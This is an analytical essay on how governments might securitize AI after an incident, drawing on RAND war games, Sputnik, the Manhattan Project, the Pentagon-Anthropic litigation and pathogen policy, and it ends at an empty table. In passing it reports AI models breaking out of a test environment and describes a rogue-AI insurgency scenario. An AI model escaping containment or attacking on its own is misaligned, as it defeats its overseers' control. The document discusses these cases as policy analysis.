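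*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen et al., 2026) describes ten runs of RAND's Viral Uplift scenario with 119 participants. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, causing a pandemic, and several states and other groups race to get similar weapons. Participants debated whether to restrict AI models or go after the people who might misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would help against any pandemic without restricting anyone's AI.

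Players who saw AI as a prize could be just as willing to go outside ordinary politics as those who saw it as a danger. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found that in another RAND scenario, Two Moonshots, participants who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted aggressive action that bypassed normal government process.

### Who can say what happened

In most of these exercises, the players depended on someone else to tell them what the AI had done. Lene Hansen and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum describe a similar dependence in *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (2009). They use the term *technification* for presenting an issue as one that only technical experts can resolve, while assuming that the technology serves an agenda nobody could object to. Most voters and politicians cannot check a claim about malicious code, so experts can act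 as securitizing actors while appearing politically neutral. Secrecy adds to their authority, because the military or private companies hold much of the evidence.

Technification can make a named threat hard to challenge. If a minister says that a rival attacked the waterworks, the opposition can accuse the minister of warmongering. The opposition has a harder time answering an agency that says with "high confidence" that the intrusion matches a known group's methods. Hansen and Nissenbaum also warn against mistaking technification for desecuritization. Handing an issue to engineers may calm the argument, but it also takes the issue out of public debate.

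They identify two other features of cyber security that help such claims succeed. One is *hypersecuritization*, the use of scenarios in which a single failure spreads almost instantly through banks, power supplies and armed forces, although no disaster on that scale has occurred. The other is the appeal to everyday experience. Someone whose credit card details have been stolen finds it easier to believe that foreign hackers could loot a bank. In the water example, this makes people more likely to accept a criminal or a rival state as the threat, since most have met online fraud or heard of foreign hackers, but few have seen an AI agent do serious harm that nobody asked for.

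One example of a cascading scenario is RAND's 1996 exercise *The Day After… in Cyberspace II*. It included Russians looting Western banks, computer viruses crashing planes and trains, and power failures at airbases. RAND's current AI exercises use a method derived from the "Day After" exercises. Such exercises can help officials prepare, but they also give them a ready-made story about who attacks and how far the damage spreads.

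Experts' authority depends on whether they can identify a culprit, as Estonia found in 2007. After the government moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn, attackers flooded Estonian websites with traffic and took down those of the president, parliament, news media and the two largest banks. The defence minister called the attack "a national security situation". The foreign minister blamed Russia after officials traced part of the first wave to internet addresses in Vladimir Putin's administration. Russia replied that anyone could have used those addresses. The second wave came from hijacked computers in about 50 countries.

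Estonia wanted its NATO allies to treat the attacks as military action, which could have triggered the alliance's collective defence commitment. NATO declined, but it sent specialists, adopted a cyber defence policy over the following year and supported a new cyber defence centre in Tallinn. It did not endorse the accusation against Russia. Hansen and Nissenbaum count this as a partial success for the securitizing move. They attribute its limits to the lack of proof that Russia was responsible and to the modest damage (the *Daily Mail* wrote that "in Estonia no one died").

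Estonia's experience suggests that a government that cannot prove who was responsible may still get new institutions and budgets, though not the most drastic measures. But Estonia had to persuade allies who were not under attack and had good reason to avoid confronting Russia. A large country that had suffered deaths at home could retaliate without asking anyone else to accept its evidence.

The company that built a frontier AI model may hold the best evidence of what the model did in an incident. The European officials in the exercises that Shamir and colleagues ran had no trustworthy way to assess FlowGPT's risks, and had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. American players in Robot Insurgency noted that most AI expertise is in the private sector, and thought the government might need partnerships with AI laboratories to understand an attack. But the company that built the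 model could also be a suspect, with an interest in blaming a criminal or a foreign state, and officials might be unable to tell whether it was right. Independent testers inside government would reduce this problem, which is probably why the European players made them a priority.

### Whether an incident would turn people against AI

People who want governments to restrain AI development often hope for a *warning shot*, an AI incident short of catastrophe that persuades people of a larger danger. Washington think tanks now use the phrase too. CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026) appeared six days after OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment. But advocates of a halt have also identified many conditions an incident would have to meet to persuade people of the larger danger.

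The event has to be reasonably likely and come early enough for governments to act on it. It should have a strong emotional impact, happen suddenly and surprise people who thought they knew what AI could do. For AI to become the named threat, in the terms of securitization theory, people must attribute the event to AI, whether or not AI caused it. The event also has to create a backlash against further development if the resulting measures are to restrain AI, because an alarming event can also persuade people to invest more. And somebody needs to have a workable policy ready.

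A pandemic would pass the tests of impact and surprise but would probably fail those of attribution and backlash. Scientists still disagree about where Covid-19 came from, and a virus designed with AI might carry no sign of AI's role. The company whose model helped might have deleted the conversation, or the culprit might have spread the work over several accounts and models. Other AI systems would be helping to design vaccines. People would probably conclude that they should prepare better for pandemics, using more AI. The priorities of the players in Viral Uplift fit this prediction, although they were told from the start that AI had generated the virus.

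Military uses of AI are even less likely to provoke a backlash. American forces have used Maven, an AI system that combines and analyses battlefield data, for years, but it spread too gradually to shock the public at any single moment. Commanders want more of it if it works well, and want to catch up if a rival's system works better, as Americans did after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957. Footage of armed robots confronting a crowd of citizens would be shocking, but viewers might blame the police force or the manufacturer rather than the AI companies whose models made the robots possible. Soldiers' families may welcome the same machines. Ukraine's General Staff has credited robots with reducing casualties by up to 30 percent.

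Cyberattacks are easier to attribute to AI, because an agent may work faster than any human could and the company that runs the model may detect the misuse. Anthropic did so in 2025, when it found that its coding tool had carried out most of an intrusion campaign. Public impact depends on what people lose. The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, caused panic buying and prompted a White House response, though the attackers never reached the pipeline's controls. A 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid cut off about 230,000 customers for a few hours, and few people outside the security community remember it.

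Even so, the backlash after a cyberattack would probably be directed at something other than AI. When Anthropic reported the 2025 campaign, it argued that the abilities the attackers had misused were also crucial for defence. If the attacker was a rival state, most of the anger would be directed at that state. One incident would not convince people that AI defences could not keep up, though repeated and serious attacks eventually might.

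The advocates who drew up these tests conclude that there may well be no warning shot that brings an adequate response. They want governments to act now, which gives them a reason to favour this conclusion, and they had little data for their judgments about each type of event. The exercises do support their view on backlash, since officials who imagined an AI disaster asked for surveillance, stronger infrastructure and AI for defence more readily than for limits on AI development.

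Some campaigners for a pause in AI development argue that an event works as a warning only for people who already have an idea of the danger, know what would confirm it and can see what to do next. In their hypothetical example, an AI controlling intensive care equipment kills several thousand patients. One hospital reports a power cut and another a faulty software update, while a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has settled on another explanation or lost interest. The campaigners conclude that persuasion has to come before an incident, because an unprepared public will be shocked but learn little.

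A similar view appears in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book arguing for a halt to frontier AI development. *Will there be warning shots?* suggests how AI companies might respond if a terrorist used a model to make a biological weapon. The companies could say that the danger was always AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build a better defence against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, they could say the model needed to be more intelligent to notice the trick.

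The supplement also gives an example of a prepared response. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, which terrorists based mainly in Afghanistan had organized, the United States later overthrew the government of Iraq. Some American officials had already wanted to do this, and the attacks gave them an opportunity. Similarly, politicians could use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence even if the AI involved was far from superintelligent. But they would need to want the ban already and be in office when the disaster happened.

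Other writers on AI risk think leaders may not need a disaster to act. Most accidents and pollution scandals did not threaten politicians themselves, so politicians could wait until voters demanded action. An uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten them too, and once they understood that, they should treat it as seriously as a possible war. These writers point to nuclear weapons, which governments took seriously before anyone had detonated one. Sceptics reply that most people form beliefs about danger from experiences that move them, and that abstract predictions rarely move them.

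The nuclear comparison shows that leaders can act on a prediction. But the American government acted on the prediction that Germany might build the bomb first, and it responded by building one itself. Fear for their own survival might make leaders take AI more seriously without making them restrain it. Whether they restrained it would depend partly on which responses they had ready. When players in Robot Insurgency suspected China, they could discuss familiar options such as mobilizing forces near Taiwan. They were unsure how to attack the rogue AI at all, and they said the United States had not done the thinking needed to plan how to find compromised systems and shut them down.

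## How an incident could bring defence control and faster development

Suppose the defence minister wins the argument over the attack on the waterworks, and the security cabinet agrees that the rival state was responsible. The rival has used AI as a weapon, so the obvious remedy is to develop better AI at home. Officials classify information about the attack and their own defences. Decisions about AI move from the ministries for trade and research to the security agencies. Outside critics no longer know enough to argue, and insiders who object could lose their security clearances. The government funds an AI programme that, five years later, has a headquarters, contractors and a workforce, although relations with the rival have improved.

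Critics who read *Situational Awareness* through securitization theory argue that unless people perceive the AI itself as the threat, national securitization will accelerate AI development and endanger the most promising ways of reducing its risks. A government that thinks it needs AI supremacy to survive will race even without a real competitor.

The condition matters because the state can be the referent object even when no rival is named as the threat. For example, a government might decide that uncontrolled AI endangers the state itself. The claim then predicts neither faster development nor restraint. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, some players wanted to develop AI quickly even after they knew that AI agents were the attackers.

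The claim is also hard to test on AI alone. Companies already race each other for customers, so faster progress after an incident would not prove that securitization caused it. Older cases are more useful, because historians can see what governments did before and after the alarm.

### When the remedy is more of the same technology

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. President Eisenhower said five days later that it did not raise his apprehensions "one iota". Newspapers and Senate Democrats were more alarmed, partly because a rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a warhead to an American city.

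Within a year of Sputnik's launch, the United States created a military research agency (ARPA, now DARPA) and a civilian space agency, NASA. Congress also passed the National Defense Education Act, which put roughly a billion dollars into education. The National Science Foundation's budget rose from $40 million in fiscal 1958 to $134 million in fiscal 1959. By 1966, NASA accounted for about 4.4 percent of federal spending.

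The American response to Sputnik fits the claim that an incident can speed up development well, since the United States named a rival as the threat and responded by building more rockets. But it had announced its own satellite project in 1955 and launched a satellite less than four months after Sputnik, so the alarm sped up work that was already under way. An AI incident would probably also speed up existing work. The priority given to space also faded, and NASA's budget was falling before astronauts reached the moon in 1969.

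A government could still choose a remedy other than AI. It could give the waterworks manual controls, arrest the gang or threaten the rival with retaliation. Estonia's allies responded to the 2007 attacks by sending specialists and setting up a defence centre. AI is more tempting when officials believe that only AI is fast enough to stop an AI attacker. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which offered its new model Mythos for defensive cyber security, and several government agencies wanted to use it.

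### Secrecy and the people it shuts out

The Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb, shows how much secrecy can limit who makes decisions. In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war production, agreed not to examine the project's factories. He received his first full briefing on 25 April 1945, almost two weeks after he became president.

Scientists on the Manhattan Project had little influence over what the government did with their work. In July 1945 Leo Szilard, whose warnings had helped start American bomb research, gathered about 70 signatures on a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first offering public terms of surrender. The petition went through official channels and did not reach Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima.

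J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the project's laboratory at Los Alamos, later advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Truman ordered work on it in 1950. Four years later the Atomic Energy Commission revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance after a hearing that examined that advice as well as his past associations with communists. The case shows that critics who hold security clearances risk losing them, although his associations make it hard to say how much his advice alone contributed to the decision.

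Governments would find it harder to keep frontier AI secret in this way. In 1943 almost nobody outside the project knew the bomb was possible, whereas millions of people now use AI models, researchers in many countries understand the basic methods, and companies employ most of the experts. A government could classify a particular attack, a military application or a new training method, but outsiders would still know enough to question its broader claims. Secrecy would work best for the newest systems, where outside criticism would matter most.

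### Work that outlasts the reason for it

Fear of a German atomic bomb led the United States to start the Manhattan Project. In November 1944, an American intelligence mission captured documents in Strasbourg showing that German scientists were far from building one. The project, which employed more than 100,000 people at its peak and cost about $2 billion, continued at full speed. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos around the end of that year because the original reason for the work had gone. Few if any of his colleagues left for similar reasons.

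Momentum is only part of the explanation, because the United States was still at war with Japan. The years after Japan's surrender are better evidence. The American stockpile grew from 9 weapons in 1946 to 299 in 1950 and more than 18,000 in 1960. By then the Soviet Union was the named threat. Officials had kept the weapons and changed the reason for them. (Attempts to put atomic energy under international control had failed in the meantime.)

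In the late 1950s American intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on closing this "missile gap". Secret flights by U-2 spy planes gave Eisenhower some of his reasons to doubt that the gap existed, but he could not publish the evidence without revealing its source. In September 1961 a new estimate put the Soviet force at only 10 to 25 launchers. By 1967 the United States had deployed 1,054 intercontinental missiles.

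In this case secrecy kept a false alarm from being corrected. The same could happen with AI, since a government that secretly learned a rival's programme was weak might be unable to say so. The false alarm was not the only reason for the missiles, though. The United States had started developing them before the 1960 campaign and wanted a force that could survive a first strike.

Surveillance after 11 September 2001 is a closer parallel to an AI incident in which someone misusing AI is named as the threat. President Bush secretly authorized new surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA) on 4 October. Three weeks later he signed the Patriot Act, which the Senate had passed 98 to 1. American intelligence spending rose from $26.7 billion in 1998 to $80.1 billion in 2010, before adjusting for inflation.

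The NSA's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records continued for more than a decade after the emergency had passed. In 2014 a federal oversight board reported that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked documents revealing the programme in 2013, and after it became public, Congress ended bulk collection in 2015.

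All four cases support the claim that naming a rival or terrorists as a threat tends to speed up development of the technology that officials think will defeat them. But these are also the cases that people who worry about acceleration remember. A fair test would include alarms that led only to speeches or committees, and no one seems to have compiled a list of those.

### How a race changes what counts as safe

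A race can also speed up AI development by making people willing to accept more risk. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that this is already happening in military AI.

The argument starts with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found modern risk analysis. Starr distinguished *risk tolerance*, which is how much risk a society or person will bear, from a *risk threshold*, which is the level above which somebody must act. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, similar to the risks of routine life. He thought that in a democracy, engineers should estimate the risk and the public's representatives should decide whether to accept it.

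Engineers express such decisions as numbers. Under the strictest of four standard "safety integrity levels", for example, a safety function may fail at most once in 10,000 times it is needed. Governments have not agreed on a comparable threshold for frontier AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and AI safety organizations have set their own, using the supposed race with China to justify risks that other safety-critical industries would reject.

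Khlaaf and Myers West cite a change in vocabulary as part of their evidence. In traditional engineering, a "safety case" is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting. AI companies have used the term for broad claims, such as that a model will not cause a large-scale catastrophe, without giving a numerical threshold or defining the catastrophe. A military buyer who hears the term may assume that the model meets the engineering standard. Khlaaf and Myers West also criticize the Pentagon's Task Force Lima, which was supposed to develop a way to evaluate such models for defence. It ended with the creation of a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation".

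The paper makes a conceptual argument with examples and doesn't measure how far arms-race claims lowered any particular threshold. Some of its history is also evidence against its argument, because Starr developed his methods during a nuclear arms race. This suggests that a race doesn't have to lower standards if public institutions set them. The paper's low estimate of what AI can do for armed forces also seems outdated given the models of 2026. But its main concern doesn't depend on that estimate, since commanders will give a more capable model more dangerous work.

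### Leicht's case that none of this is inevitable

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, Leicht argued in March 2025 that people were wrong to treat a security takeover of AI as inevitable. He uses "securitisation" more loosely than the Copenhagen School, to mean any shift in decisions about AI from civilian and commercial circles to national security ones. He places the Manhattan Project at the most securitized end of the spectrum, energy production in the middle, and the internet near the other end.

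At the time, AI contracts were a tiny part of the American defence budget. When Trump presented Stargate, a plan for $500 billion of private investment in computing power for OpenAI, he talked almost entirely about civilian benefits and risks. Leicht thought a government eager to securitize AI would hardly have missed this chance to do so.

He gave several commercial reasons for the restraint. The way to develop more advanced AI was to build products that people would pay for, so companies needed no orders to pursue it. Venture capital was covering the cost, and competition among American companies kept them from becoming complacent. The military value of ordinary progress also seemed modest compared with its economic value, because armed forces need more reliability than offices do.

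The political barriers to a government takeover of AI development were its expense and ideological opposition to such a heavy intervention in private business. The technology investors and executives in Trump's coalition wanted the government to spend less and leave them alone. Even officials hawkish on China could see AI as a race that the United States was already winning. Leicht did not think these barriers would always hold, and said that an external shock could help security interests overcome them. A serious AI incident would be such a shock.

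Leicht also thought that predictions of securitization could be self-fulfilling. Leading developers might welcome securitization because close ties to the government would protect them from new competitors. Defence technology companies wanted contracts. Safety advocates faced an administration that disliked regulating commercial products but might accept controls on a strategic asset. Once enough influential people said that securitization was coming, others would rewrite their proposals in security language to avoid being left out. The account of incentives is plausible, but Leicht offers little evidence that they influenced particular people, and he grants that the predictions might simply be right.

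Leicht lists five risks of defence control. Officials could dismiss outside experts for not knowing the secret facts, and could take decisions away from democratic oversight. The change would be hard to reverse once contractors and the Pentagon depended on it. Unequal access to AI could provoke conflict between states. Government control could damage the competition and investment that have put American AI ahead. A military race could lead developers to take less care over safety. To avoid these outcomes, he hopes for a coalition of free-market advocates, opponents of foreign conflict, and safety groups, including some leading AI companies.

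### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A year later the American government tried to take more control over one company's AI, and no incident had prompted it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

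On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to compel it. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Either measure would have denied the company a say in how the armed forces used its model.

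After Anthropic refused, Trump ordered every federal agency on 27 February to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In securitization theory's terms, Trump and Hegseth were the securitizing actors, the nation and its troops were the referent objects, and Anthropic, an American company, was the named threat. Agencies began to comply the same day. The Pentagon's formal designation followed a few days later and relied on a four-page memorandum. The memorandum cited the risk that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations, and the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

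Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it. The law Hegseth cited was meant for sabotage by adversaries, and Anthropic had no technical means of changing or shutting down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. Lin also noted that, the day after the designation, a senior Pentagon official wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract, and that the government was still discussing how to use Mythos.

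The Pentagon's supporters think Lin gave too little weight to a real military problem. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that commanders face uncertainty if a supplier reserves control over lawful uses of a system they depend on. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed it was free to do, but a weaker reason to forbid a company that sells boots to the army from buying Claude for its accountants.

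The Pentagon did better in a parallel case about a different supply-chain law. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation. The court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military AI purchases during an active conflict. At a hearing in May, two of the three judges questioned whether they could legally second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

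Those two judges upheld the designation on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and in late November Morse thought it probably would (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

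The dispute is strong evidence that defence officials wanted control over the military use of AI and would go outside ordinary procurement to get it. It also supports the prediction that critics lose access, since the Pentagon counted Anthropic's public criticism as part of the risk in its memorandum. The appeals court's reasoning in April suggests that judges would be even more cautious after a deadly AI attack.

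The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is weaker evidence for the rest of the chain. The Pentagon did not try to direct how Anthropic trained its models, and much of the dispute took place on social media and in open court. The effect on speed was mixed. Unrestricted access would have let the armed forces use AI for more purposes, but the ban deprived them of a model that Hegseth himself had credited with "exquisite capabilities".

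By late 2026, some of Leicht's barriers had weakened. This dispute and the June export controls showed that the administration had become less reluctant to intervene in private AI companies. Doubts about military value had also weakened, and agencies were competing for access to Mythos. But private companies still built the frontier models, largely with private money, and competition among them was still strong. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the ban. In September, *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) still described the heads of AI companies as individuals who decide when to release powerful models. The Energy Secretary had called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, but the government had not taken over the companies' laboratories.

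### Could defence control slow AI down?

People who predict an AI Manhattan Project often assume that military control, secrecy and speed come together. Governments have combined them in different ways.

| Programme | Who controlled it | Secrecy | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1942–1945 | US Army | Very high | Fast |
| Moon landings, 1961–1969 | Civilian agency | Mostly low | Fast |
| American nuclear power, 1946–1954 | Civilian commission | High | Slow |
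| British public-key cryptography, from 1970 | Intelligence agency | Very high | Early discovery, little use |

After the Second World War, Congress gave atomic energy to a civilian commission but kept much of the science secret and barred private companies from owning reactors. The commission built weapons quickly, and the navy launched a nuclear submarine in January 1954. Private companies could not own a reactor until a new law passed later that year, and the first full-scale American nuclear power station did not open until the end of 1957. Cheap coal and difficult engineering also slowed nuclear power, but the ban on private ownership and the secrecy probably added to the delay. National securitization sped up the technology's military uses and delayed its civilian ones.

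Between 1970 and 1974, mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out the principles of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. GCHQ made little use of it and did not reveal it until 1997. Academics in the United States rediscovered the idea in 1976 and 1977 and published it, and it became a foundation of secure commerce on the internet.

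Secrecy can slow work even inside a crash programme. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that young technicians doing calculations at Los Alamos finished three problems in nine months without knowing what the numbers were for. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them, they finished nine problems in three months. The group also improved its methods, so secrecy may not explain the whole difference, but Feynman believed the technicians improved them because they knew the purpose of the work.

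Frontier AI may be more exposed to this kind of damage than the bomb was, because customers and investors pay for it. If a government took over a leading company and stopped it from selling its models, it would have to replace that money. It would also lose researchers who could not get a security clearance or did not want one. This is the reasoning behind Leicht's warning about competition and investment. That warning and his warning about a dangerous race can both be true, since a state programme could cut corners on safety and still progress more slowly than the companies had.

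A takeover could also speed up development, because a government could pool the chips and researchers that rival companies now keep apart, and override local objections to new power stations. Nobody has tried this with frontier AI, so it is hard to say whether the overall effect would be faster or slower development.

The government could avoid most of the risk of slowing AI by leaving the companies private. It could buy from several of them, insist on unrestricted military use and let investors keep funding new models. The Pentagon was already moving in this direction in 2026, and an attack blamed on a rival would give it a stronger argument for bigger contracts and fewer restrictions.

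## What happened when pathogens were named as security threats

The arms races and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic all involved a human opponent. Some AI researchers want governments to treat the AI itself as the threat, and the closest precedent is how governments have treated dangerous pathogens. If securitization speeds up a technology only because there is a human rival to beat, naming a virus as the threat should lead to restraint.

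Governments have securitized pathogens both during outbreaks and in laboratories. In an outbreak the pathogen is already spreading, and the measures apply to patients, travellers and borders. A pathogen in a laboratory is under somebody's control, and the measures apply to the scientists who work with it. An AI system that had escaped its operators would resemble a spreading pathogen, while a model in a company's data centre is more like a pathogen in a laboratory freezer.

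### HIV/AIDS at the Security Council

On 10 January 2000, US Vice President Al Gore chaired a UN Security Council meeting on the effect of AIDS on peace and security in Africa. People who saw AIDS as a security issue argued that it was killing soldiers, police and civil servants faster than some states could replace them, and that peacekeepers could catch it or spread it on a mission. In July the Council unanimously adopted the US-sponsored Resolution 1308. According to the United Nations (2000), it was the Council's first resolution on a health issue.

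The United States was the securitizing actor, and the other members of the UN Security Council were its audience. The named threat was HIV/AIDS, and the referent objects were peacekeeping forces and the stability of African states. But the measures were mild, and none required anyone to go outside ordinary politics. The Council urged governments to consider voluntary testing and counselling for troops before deployment, and asked for more training for peacekeepers. The closing paragraphs of its *Resolution 1308 (2000)* express only "keen interest" in further discussion of access to treatment.

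Rushton, who studied how UN bodies discussed AIDS, doubts that the resolution marks a successful securitization, and found that the UN system had not come to treat the disease mainly as a security issue. The resolution's wording supports this doubt, since the Council said that the pandemic, "if unchecked, may pose a risk to stability and security", which is weaker than declaring an emergency.

Funding did increase. In 2003 President Bush announced a plan to spend $15 billion over five years on AIDS, mostly in Africa. But he called the plan "a work of mercy", so the security argument can explain only part of the increase.

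In *Should HIV/AIDS be securitized?*, Elbe (2006) asked whether the attention and money gained by presenting HIV/AIDS as a security threat were worth the harms. One harm was that security language shifts the response from civil society to armed forces and intelligence agencies, which can override the civil liberties of people with HIV. Another was that governments would help other countries only as far as it served their own interests. They might also treat soldiers and political elites first, because security depends on them. Describing people's illness as an overwhelming threat would also undo years of work to persuade the public to treat HIV as a normal condition. Elbe concluded that securitization theory could not resolve the dilemma.

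Elbe was warning about what security language could lead to, more than reporting documented effects of Resolution 1308. Governments had done some of the things Elbe feared long before AIDS reached the Security Council. Cuba began confining people with HIV to sanatoriums in 1986, and the United States barred most foreigners with HIV from 1987 until 2010. Elbe's warning about soldiers and elites may be the most relevant to AI, since a government could restrict the public's access to a dangerous model while letting its own agencies use it.

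Selgelid and Enemark's *Infectious Diseases, Security and Ethics* discusses having governments securitize only fast-spreading diseases. This would limit the occasions for suspending people's rights, but it would exclude HIV, which spreads slowly and has killed tens of millions of people.

### Influenza and Ebola

By the mid-2000s, H5N1 bird flu had killed few people but might have gone on to kill a great many. More than half of the people known to have caught it died, but it rarely passed from one person to another. In October 2005, President George W. Bush suggested using the armed forces to enforce quarantines. On 1 November, when the virus had killed about 60 people worldwide, he asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for a flu pandemic. Congress approved $3.8 billion in December.

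The named threat was thus a form of the virus that did not exist yet. People who warn about future AI systems must also persuade others to act on a danger that has not arrived, and the flu case shows that a legislature will sometimes pay for protection against one. It helped that the 1918 pandemic had killed tens of millions, so people knew how deadly flu could be. It also helped that Bush asked Congress only for money and for legal protection for vaccine makers, neither of which restricted ordinary people. The pandemic did not come, so we don't know whether Americans would have accepted soldiers enforcing a quarantine.

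Governments did not stay united against the shared threat either. Early in 2007 Indonesia, which had suffered more H5N1 deaths than almost any other country, revealed that it had stopped sending virus samples to the World Health Organization (WHO). An Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain, and Indonesia did not expect to be able to afford it. The health minister claimed sovereignty over the country's viruses, while richer governments said that withholding samples endangered everyone. Governments took until 2011 to agree on a system that promised poorer countries a share of vaccines in return for samples.

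The Security Council went further with Ebola than it had with AIDS. On 18 September 2014 it declared the outbreak in West Africa a "threat to international peace and security". Science's *U.N. Security Council passes historic resolution to confront Ebola* describes the session as the Council's first emergency meeting on a public health crisis. In Resolution 2177, which passed unanimously, the Council asked countries to send health workers and supplies to Liberia, Sierra Leone and Guinea and not to isolate the three countries.

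Two days earlier, President Obama had announced that about 3,000 American troops would go to Liberia. Britain sent soldiers to Sierra Leone, and the UN set up its first emergency health mission. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000 people, and it is hard to say how many more would have died without this help. The American forces built 11 treatment centres in Liberia, but new infections fell before most of them opened, and together they treated only 28 Ebola patients. Canada and Australia stopped issuing visas to people from the affected countries, although the Council had asked governments not to isolate those countries.

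In August 2014, a month before the resolution, Liberia's government had tried a more typical security measure. Soldiers sealed off West Point, a crowded slum in the capital, to stop the virus from spreading. Residents fought to get out, the soldiers opened fire, and a boy of 15 died. The government lifted the quarantine after ten days. It had convinced itself that the emergency justified force, but the quarantine also depended on the cooperation of tens of thousands of residents who had never accepted that claim. Unlike a missile strike ordered by a prime minister, disease control often has this second audience of people who must comply.

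### Where people refused the claim about Covid-19

Many governments gained emergency powers to fight Covid-19 in March 2020, but the claim that the virus justified such powers failed in some places. Brazil's president, Jair Bolsonaro, compared the disease to "a little flu" and opposed lockdowns. State governors imposed them anyway, and in April the Supreme Court ruled that they could. President John Magufuli of Tanzania stopped publishing case numbers that spring and declared in June that prayer had freed the country of the virus.

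Acceptance of emergency measures could also fade. In March 2020, Wisconsin's state government ordered people to stay at home. When it extended the order, Republican legislators sued, and in May the state's supreme court struck the order down by four votes to three, although the virus had not become less dangerous. Emergency measures that required people to give up useful AI tools might lose support in the same way, probably faster if the danger were less visible than full hospitals.

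The Security Council declared Ebola a threat to peace in a single afternoon, but it took more than three months to agree on a resolution about Covid-19 because the United States and China disagreed over whether to mention the WHO. President Trump had been calling the disease the "Chinese virus". Nobody had a powerful rival to blame for Ebola, but the dispute over Covid-19's origin let governments name either the virus or a rival country as the threat. They would have the same choice in an AI incident whenever the model came from a rival country.

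The American government committed more than $10 billion to developing and buying vaccines. Few people objected to expanding this kind of biology, since vaccines don't make viruses more dangerous. It was harder to decide what to do about laboratories that handle and alter pathogens, a question that had come up two decades earlier.

### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, just after the attacks on New York and Washington, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American news organizations and two senators. Five people died and 17 fell ill. The letters contained Islamist slogans, and suspicion at first fell on al-Qaeda and Iraq.

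Congress tightened the rules on *select agents*, the pathogens and toxins that the government considers most dangerous. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009), a report by Congress's audit office, describes the changes. The government had regulated the transfer of select agents between laboratories since 1996. The Patriot Act of October 2001 made it a crime to possess a biological agent in a type or quantity that no peaceful purpose justified, and it barred some foreigners and people with criminal records from receiving select agents. A 2002 law extended the rules to anyone who possessed or used select agents. Laboratories had to register, submit their staff to FBI checks, write security plans, report thefts and admit inspectors without notice. Violations could bring a fine of up to $500,000 for an institution or five years in prison for a person.

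The government also enforced the rules. By April 2009 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which runs much of the programme, had referred 48 institutions for possible penalties, and 13 of them had paid or owed a total of almost $2 million. The rules were ordinary laws, enforced by inspectors and fines, and so were closer to riskification than to emergency rule. But Congress might not have passed them so quickly without the letters.

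At the same time, the government spent far more on studying the pathogens it was restricting. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* (2007) tracks this spending, and GAO counted the laboratories. Many of the new laboratories were at biosafety level 3 (BSL-3), the second-highest of four levels, which is meant for agents that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled.

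| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
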